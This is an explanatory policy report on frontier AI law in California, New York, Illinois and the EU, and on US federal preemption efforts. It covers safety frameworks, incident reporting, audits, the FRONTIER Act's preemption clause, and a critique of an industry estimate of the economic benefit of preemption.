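# Frontier AI rules in the United States, its states and the European Union: what is measured, who gets access, and when governments may step in

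## The laws and public bodies now in place

Frontier AI regulation is the law that governs developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It applies to the model and the company that trains it, whereas most other AI law covers particular uses, such as how a bank scores loan applicants or how a chatbot interacts with children. Lawmakers justify frontier rules by the risk that a model could cause harm on a very large scale, for example by giving expert help in making a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

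As of early December 2026, the United States and the European Union have four binding sets of frontier AI rules. Three are state laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois, of which only California's is in force. The fourth is the chapter on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The US federal government has no such law. It tests models by agreement with their developers, and bills are pending in Congress.

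### Four basic terms

In policy debate, a *frontier model* is one of a small group of highly capable general-purpose models that might do unusually serious harm. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the category in roughly this way. A statute needs a threshold that companies can check, and all three states base theirs on the amount of computation used in training. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and later training that modifies an existing model. The EU uses the term *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk* and sets a lower threshold.

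*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical parameters, called weights, and each adjustment takes a countable number of multiplications and additions. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which measures a total rather than a speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, confuses the two by expanding FLOPs as operations "per second". A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and a hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days, but the training compute would be the same.

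A *safety framework* is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. California requires it to cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The state defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists.

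The legislature left developers to set their own thresholds. It found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but inconsistently, and it made publication compulsory. The state can penalise a developer that fails to publish a framework, makes materially false statements about it, or does not follow it. On a plain reading, a developer that sets a lenient threshold and keeps to it has complied.

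*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating any subject within Congress's powers. A federal rule also overrides a conflicting state rule even if Congress has not said that it does. Congress can set a federal *ceiling*, which bars stricter state rules, or a federal *floor*, which overrides only weaker ones.

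### Why authority is divided

American states do not need permission from Congress to regulate AI developers. The Constitution leaves them broad powers over public health and safety, and *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* (Sanders, 2026) bases its case for state leadership on those powers. States can use them until Congress acts, which it has not done. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. President Trump has tried to restrain the states by executive order, but the order is not a statute. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the main attempts to override the states over the past year as that order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement.

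The states planned for a federal law. The California Legislature's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. It also allows state officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same provision for incident reporting. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further and allows a federal rule to replace the whole Act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

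The EU legislated before its member states did. The AI Act rests mainly on the power the member states have given the EU to harmonise rules for the single market, the area in which goods and services circulate without internal barriers. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states, without national statutes to carry it out. The Act also makes the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the sole supervisor of providers of general-purpose models across the single market.

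### From SB 1047 to Illinois

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used training compute to identify the models whose developers had to report to the federal government. CSIS traces the thresholds in later state bills to that order. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but the states kept training compute as their measure.

California's legislature had by then passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It put duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry fought the bill hard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, what a better law might contain. *The California Report on Frontier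 AI Policy*, which the group published on 17 June 2025, emphasized transparency and tests by outside experts.

It was unclear at the time whether the states would be free to act on such advice, because the budget bill before Congress contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote is weaker evidence of support for state regulation than the margin suggests, because the moratorium would have barred state rules without putting federal ones in their place, and a senator who favoured a national standard could well have voted against it. Supporters of preemption tried again that year through the annual defence bill. *The Patchwork Myth*, an opinion essay in Commonplace, attributes the withdrawal of that attempt to public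 opposition.

Wiener came back in July 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which he had introduced earlier and now rewrote around transparency duties and whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The shutdown requirement did not return. A duty to hire outside evaluators was added in July and removed before the bill reached Governor Newsom, who signed it on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and quotes Newsom on the need for such laws "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

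New York adopted nearly the same text as California, but through a longer process. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached a compromise in which she would sign the original and the legislature would then pass a second bill to rewrite it. Hochul signed the first bill in December 2025 and the second on 27 March 2026.

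That second bill repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions almost word for word. The framework duties in the two states are very close, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A strict regulator could treat this difference as significant.

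Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law adopts California's template and adds a yearly independent audit, which both other states had considered and dropped. At the signing, the Daily Herald reported, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to.

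The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three statutes appear to be intentionally coordinated. Their shared wording certainly shows borrowing, but that could have happened without a joint plan. CSIS concludes instead that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act fit that account well, but the Illinois audit requirement fits it less well. No developer has yet had to undergo such an audit.

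The EU's AI Act became law in mid-2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, through fines or otherwise, until 2 August 2026.

### The regimes and their dates

| Regime | Legal status | Start date | Supervising body | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Statute, in force | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues for penalties | Frontier developers; the framework duty and the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers |
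| New York: RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Statute, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues for penalties | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York, with heavier duties for large ones; academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt |
| Illinois: SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Statute, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones |
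| European Union: AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Regulation, in force | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through the AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties for models with systemic risk |
| US federal government | No frontier statute; voluntary testing | No statutory date | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Only developers that agree to take part |

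All three states define a *large frontier developer* as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, though accounts disagree about the date because the statute has no clause that sets one. California's default rule therefore applies. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, most bills that a governor signs in one year take effect on the following 1 January, unless they are urgent or set their own date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, also gives 1 January 2026. The statute mentions 1 January 2027, but that date applies to the state's own paperwork, such as the first yearly summary of incidents and the first official advice on whether the definition of a frontier model still fits.

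New York's 2025 law was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after enactment, but an amendment changed the date to 1 January 2027.

The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the company disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules in 2027, and the framework and the audit in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly set a later date only for the framework and the audit, so incident reports, and the transparency reports that must accompany a new model, seem to start in 2027 as well. A large developer would then have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, such a developer should already have one, because California requires it.

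The three state supervisors have different roles. California's Office of Emergency Services collects and reviews reports, and SB 53 lets it make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules. New York's office has a general power to write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls its authority broad. The Illinois Act contains no clause comparable to New York's.

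New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the supervisor's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons, and the supervisor does not assess the model. None of the three states requires approval of a frontier model before release.

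The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is one million dollars per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and a maximum of three million dollars for later ones. One million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large, although penalties for multiple violations can add up.

### Bills and voluntary promises

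The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the federal proposal closest to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, after publishing a discussion draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered on 4 June. Trahan has since outlined a rewrite that would preempt only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. The bill is not law, and it lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers.

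More states may legislate. Michigan and Massachusetts have frontier AI bills at earlier stages. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports in 2026. Keith reports that Fiefia told a panel he would bring it back in the coming session.

The federal government's own testing depends on developers' consent. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models (Mondaq, *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI*, 2026). Federal officials do have some compulsory powers under older statutes. In the same month, they used export controls to cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models.

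Twenty AI companies have also signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, but no one supervises whether they keep them. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary too, but the duties in the AI Act bind providers whether or not they sign. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets those duties, while other providers have to satisfy the AI Office by other means.

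## The case for one national standard

The White House, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, a technology trade group) and the Republican sponsors of federal bills want Congress to set one rule for AI developers and stop states from adding their own. Their best argument is that a developer trains a frontier model once and sells the same model everywhere. It cannot sensibly train separate versions for California and New York, so a large state that regulates training also decides what people in the other 49 states will use, though they had no vote. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and ...".

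Catastrophic risks strengthen this argument because the harm from an engineered pathogen or an automated attack on power grids would not stop at a state border. The officials who know most about biological weapons and foreign hackers work for the federal government, and they can use classified intelligence that state emergency officials do not normally see.

Supporters also argue that conflicting rules hurt small companies most, since reading and applying a statute costs a firm of twenty people nearly as much as a firm of twenty thousand. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. Fritz and Giardini, who compared 11 national AI rulebooks, also argue that conflicting rules hurt small companies most in the world market. They found that governments with the same aims wrote different requirements,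 for example on when to report an incident, to whom, and with what information. But they call a universal rulebook neither realistic nor desirable.

That survey records worry about AI laws in general. The small-firm argument fits frontier laws poorly because the heaviest state duties fall only on large frontier developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the federal FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Start-ups that build on another company's model could still pay indirectly if the developer passes on its costs. The argument is stronger against laws on hiring software or chatbots, which cover far more businesses.

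### What the administration has tried

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. This one also requires agencies to stay within existing law and gives nobody a right to sue under it. Its effect therefore depends on what agencies can do with the powers they already have.

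The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced it on 9 January 2026. The task force could not annul state laws itself and had to persuade a judge to do so. Her successor, Todd Blanche, has since merged it into a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports. The new body deals largely with criminal and foreign misuse of AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists civil litigation among its duties, so the Justice Department can still sue states, though it may focus less on doing so.

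Trump also tried to use federal money against state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws within 90 days and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their funding under BEAD, the federal programme that pays for high-speed internet. The condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, and applies only as far as federal law allows. A state can keep its law and forgo the money, and it could also argue in court that Congress created BEAD to extend broadband, not to influence AI policy. The drafters seem to have expected this objection, because they told the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, which a state with an AI law could meet by promising not to enforce it during the grant.

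A less noticed instruction bears most directly on the frontier statutes. After the Commerce Department publishes its list, the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The statutes in California, New York and Illinois mostly require reporting and disclosure. However, Congress gave the commission authority over communications by wire and radio, and a court might well doubt that this authority covers a developer's safety reports.

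The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 creates no obligations and does not direct agencies to regulate, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes it as a call on Congress to legislate. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for otherwise lawful activity, or penalise developers for a third party's illegal use of a model.

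The framework contains very little to replace the state frontier laws. It recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It does not recommend compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports or audits, and it opposes any new federal rulemaking body. This is a weakness in the White House's position, because if catastrophic risk is a national matter, one would expect the national standard to address it.

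The administration's least formal tool was a letter opposing a frontier AI bill in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have required them to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but never passed the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal effect, but it may have done more to stop a frontier law than any of the formal measures, although the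 timing alone cannot show how many votes it changed.

### Two legal theories

Without a new statute from Congress, the administration has to show that state AI laws already violate federal law or the Constitution. One way is *conflict preemption*. Courts find a conflict when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Both tests require a federal law, and Congress has passed none on frontier models, so the administration has turned to older laws.

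The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argues that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices can override some state AI laws. FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement to this effect on 1 July after a 2-0 vote. The commission reasons that users expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that distorts those answers for an undisclosed ideological purpose may be deceiving them. If a state law requires the company to do this, it conflicts with federal law, which prevails. The commission's example was Colorado's AI Act, which was intended to prevent discrimination by automated systems.

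The statement has limited legal weight. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and this one was still a proposal at the end of November. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) adds that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) points out that the statement's example was out of date, because Colorado had already repealed the law.

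The theory has another difficulty, because the FTC accepts that companies can shape what users expect through clear and prominent disclosure, according to National Law Review (2026). A company could then follow the state law and tell its users so, which would remove the conflict in many cases. The theory also does not seem to reach the frontier statutes, which require developers to publish and report but do not order a model to give a false answer. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents does so under a safety policy it wrote itself.

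The other theory rests on the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have long read it as a limit on the states even where Congress has not acted. A state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, and a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The executive order repeats a broader argument, that some states unlawfully regulate conduct beyond their borders. That argument has been harder to win with since 2023, when the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* upheld a California law on pork sales even though it changed how farmers in other states had to raise pigs.

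The theory currently looks weak when applied to frontier models. The three statutes treat local and outside developers alike, and they are so similar that a company can reuse most of its compliance work. The burden would be much easier to prove if states began to impose incompatible rules on how developers train models.

### What happened in Colorado

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the AI Act, which placed duties on companies that make or use automated systems for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* counts four legal theories in the complaint, among them a Commerce Clause claim that the law reached conduct outside Colorado and burdened interstate trade. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state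 AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The department did not rely on interstate commerce, and even a complete victory on equal protection would have had little bearing on a law about catastrophic risk.

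No such victory came. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until after a ruling on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the order as a court blocking the law, which could mislead readers. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the judge had granted a joint motion that Colorado's attorney general supported, partly because the legislature might soon change the law. Governor Jared Polis signed a much weaker replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the merits, so the administration got a good part of what it wanted but no precedent.

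It has not obtained one elsewhere either. In August the department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, is more similar to the frontier statutes. Jenner & Block report that xAI also failed to get an injunction against that law, and appealed.

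### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

A statute would remove most of this uncertainty, because Congress can undoubtedly regulate a product sold across the country. As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state laws and impose federal duties on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Those duties would fill the gap in the White House framework, but the bill also gives rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, which the White House might dislike.

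Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including its test results;
- audits and other outside checks of that work;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

These are the core of the California, New York and Illinois statutes. Whistleblower protection is not on the list, so state rules on it would probably remain in force.

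Four savings clauses protect other state powers. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. They could regulate those who use or deploy AI systems, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. They could also protect minors from harm by AI systems and set rules for how their own governments buy and use AI. Under these clauses, a bill like Utah's HB 286 would lose its safety plans and incident reports but keep its child protection plans.

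The bill does not define "new". California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, while a developer could reply that the ban on enforcing state laws would be pointless if it exempted existing ones. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework, but section 9 has no delayed start. On the developers' reading, California's framework duty could therefore lapse a year before the federal one began.

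Preemption would also apply more broadly than the federal duties, which cover only developers of frontier models. Section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, the Act would not require its developer to disclose the risk, and a state could not require it either. Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June discussion draft limited preemption to three years.

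### The 600 billion dollar estimate

*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, but the paper's method can be judged separately from that lobbying.

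About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper procurement. Wagener takes a 15 percent productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumes, without measuring it, that uniform rules would raise adoption among federal contractors by 20 percent. Together these give a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a projection by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, or roughly $660 billion in that year. He multiplies each year's gain by 17.3 percent, the usual federal share of national income, and adds up the results. But Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener labels the higher path "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compares it with the official forecast, so he in effect assumes that AI would add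 nothing to that forecast if states kept their laws.

The total depends heavily on this step. If preemption accounted for 20 percent of the gain, in line with the adoption figure Wagener uses for procurement, the extra revenue would be roughly $112 billion and the total roughly $151 billion. Nobody has shown that 20 percent is right either. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The estimate then more than doubled because he changed his assumptions about AI and the economy, not because he had new evidence about what state laws cost.

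CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The figures come from a list last updated on 10 July 2025 and cover bills on every AI topic. All three frontier statutes became law after that date, so none of them is among the 131.

Wagener answers critics that he used the lowest of four leading projections and that the true benefit could be much larger. This defends his estimate of how much AI will add to the economy, but critics dispute how much of that gain state laws would prevent. His better reply is about future laws. Each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, he writes, and a single state's liability rule can keep a product off the national market if the seller cannot avoid that state. This concern is reasonable for frontier developers, since Illinois has already gone beyond California's template and other states may follow.

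The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) responds to the same concern with a more modest proposal, that Congress preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it works out a lasting framework. This would stop the rules from diverging further, and the case for it does not rely on the $600 billion figure. But the proposal depends on Congress completing that framework, since pausing state frontier laws without a federal replacement would leave developers with no binding American frontier rules in the meantime.

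## The case for state laws above a federal minimum

Many state legislators of both parties oppose even a temporary freeze on their powers. They want Congress to set a minimum that every frontier developer must meet and to let states require more. The privacy group EPIC and Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, share this view. They worry about how mistakes by Congress would be corrected. A state can add protections missing from a federal minimum in its next session, but only Congress can raise a federal ceiling that is too low. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, while California, New York and Illinois passed three between them in less than a year.

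Speed matters because AI models, and officials' views of them, can change within months. The White House framework of 20 March 2026 contained almost nothing on frontier safety. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards in what Trump administration officials said and did about AI. By early June the president had signed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models. If Congress had enacted a three-year freeze on state AI laws in March, states could not have updated their laws in response to these developments until 2029.

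### The three-year freeze

Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, proposed such a freeze on 4 June in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, for three years after enactment the draft would have preempted any state or local law specifically targeting AI model development. States would have kept their general laws, court-made remedies such as negligence claims, and laws on how people use or deploy AI.

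Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier statutes in California, New York and Illinois, and Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state laws such as Illinois's. The office's account is better evidence, and it fits the wording of the clause.

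On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress asking it to reject the freeze. The Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) names Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, as the organisers. The signers included Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill, HB 286, the White House had opposed. The legislators predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws it was not meant to cover. This is plausible because it is often unclear whether a law regulates development or use. A rule that chatbots must not encourage self-harm regulates use, but a developer may have to retrain the model to comply, and could argue that the rule regulates development.

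The signers also complained that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. They were wrong about frontier safety, because the draft required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and undergo independent audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. A month-long violation could have cost about $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The complaint was fairer on other subjects, because the freeze covered every AI model and the draft offered no federal rule to replace state laws on, for example, training models with copyrighted works.

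Bullock calls the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from advocacy groups, points out that Congress could pass the useful parts separately at any time. That is true in principle, but some of the votes for those parts probably depended on preemption. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and they would have had less reason to back new duties without preemption.

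Fiefia told a panel in Washington on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith reports this as a criticism of the "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year clause comes from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft's safety provisions in July, would displace fewer state laws but has no expiry date, so Fiefia's objection applies more strongly to it.

He also proposed that states keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This concedes a good deal to supporters of a single national standard, because catastrophic risk is the main subject of the three frontier statutes. Taken literally, Fiefia's proposal would make those statutes stopgaps until Congress acts. It is fairly close to section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced, under which the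 federal government would take over regulation of catastrophic risk but states could still protect minors. Someone can therefore oppose a freeze without supporting permanent state frontier laws.

### States as laboratories

Fiefia and the letter's signers call the states laboratories of democracy, an idea that goes back to a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis. They argue that states can try different rules and Congress can later adopt the ones that work. So far, though, the frontier laws are small variations on one design. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

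New York and Illinois both added disclosure statements and higher fines for repeated violations. New York also gave its supervisor power to write rules and shortened the deadline for incident reports, while Illinois added a yearly independent audit. Connecticut's narrower law concentrates on internal channels for reporting risks and on protection for whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules.

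Almost all of these state rules are too new to have produced results. California's law has been in force for eleven months, so outsiders can check whether developers have published their frameworks. But the state's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January, and neither New York's law nor Illinois's has taken effect. States therefore cannot yet learn from one another whether audits find anything, or whether New York's stronger office changes what companies do.

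The states' revisions so far have also come from bargaining rather than experience. New York rewrote the RAISE Act nine months before its start date, after the governor objected to the first version. This shows that states can change a law quickly, but the case for leaving them free also depends on their learning from the results, which is still a prediction.

Comparing states will be difficult even with more time. California's rules also affect the models people use in Ohio, so no state can serve as a control group. Catastrophes are rare enough that several years without one would be poor evidence that a law had worked. States can still measure narrower outcomes, such as how often auditors find faults that developers missed, how quickly incident reports arrive, and how much compliance costs. If Congress had passed the freeze at the end of 2026, Illinois could not have begun its audits until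 the end of 2029. Federal audits would have supplied some of the same evidence, but from only one audit design.

### Trahan's November rewrite

Trahan has moved a long way from the June draft, as a comparison of the three versions shows.

| Version | State laws that would give way | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Any law specifically targeting the development of AI models | Three years |
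| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | New substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No expiry date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal bill | Full text not released |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's preemption clause is aimed at the frontier statutes in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that changes this clause to "floor preemption", which Broadband Breakfast explains would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by 29 November, so the exact legal test is unknown.

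Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The sponsors' summary of the July bill, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. His hesitation is easy to understand, because a federal minimum would still let states add their own stricter rules.

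EPIC's director, Alan Butler, described a slightly different plan at the December panel. Congress would find the strongest protections that states have enacted and match them in federal law. Ordinary conflict preemption would then settle direct contradictions between state and federal law. Nobody would have to make the difficult judgment of which law is more protective.

### Which law is more protective?

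Suppose federal law requires an audit once a year, as the July bill does, and the audit covers all ten subjects in a developer's safety framework. Suppose a state requires audits twice a year, but only of how the developer protects its model weights. A weakness in that protection could go unnoticed for twelve months under the federal law but only six under the state's, even though the federal law requires ten checks a year and the state law two.

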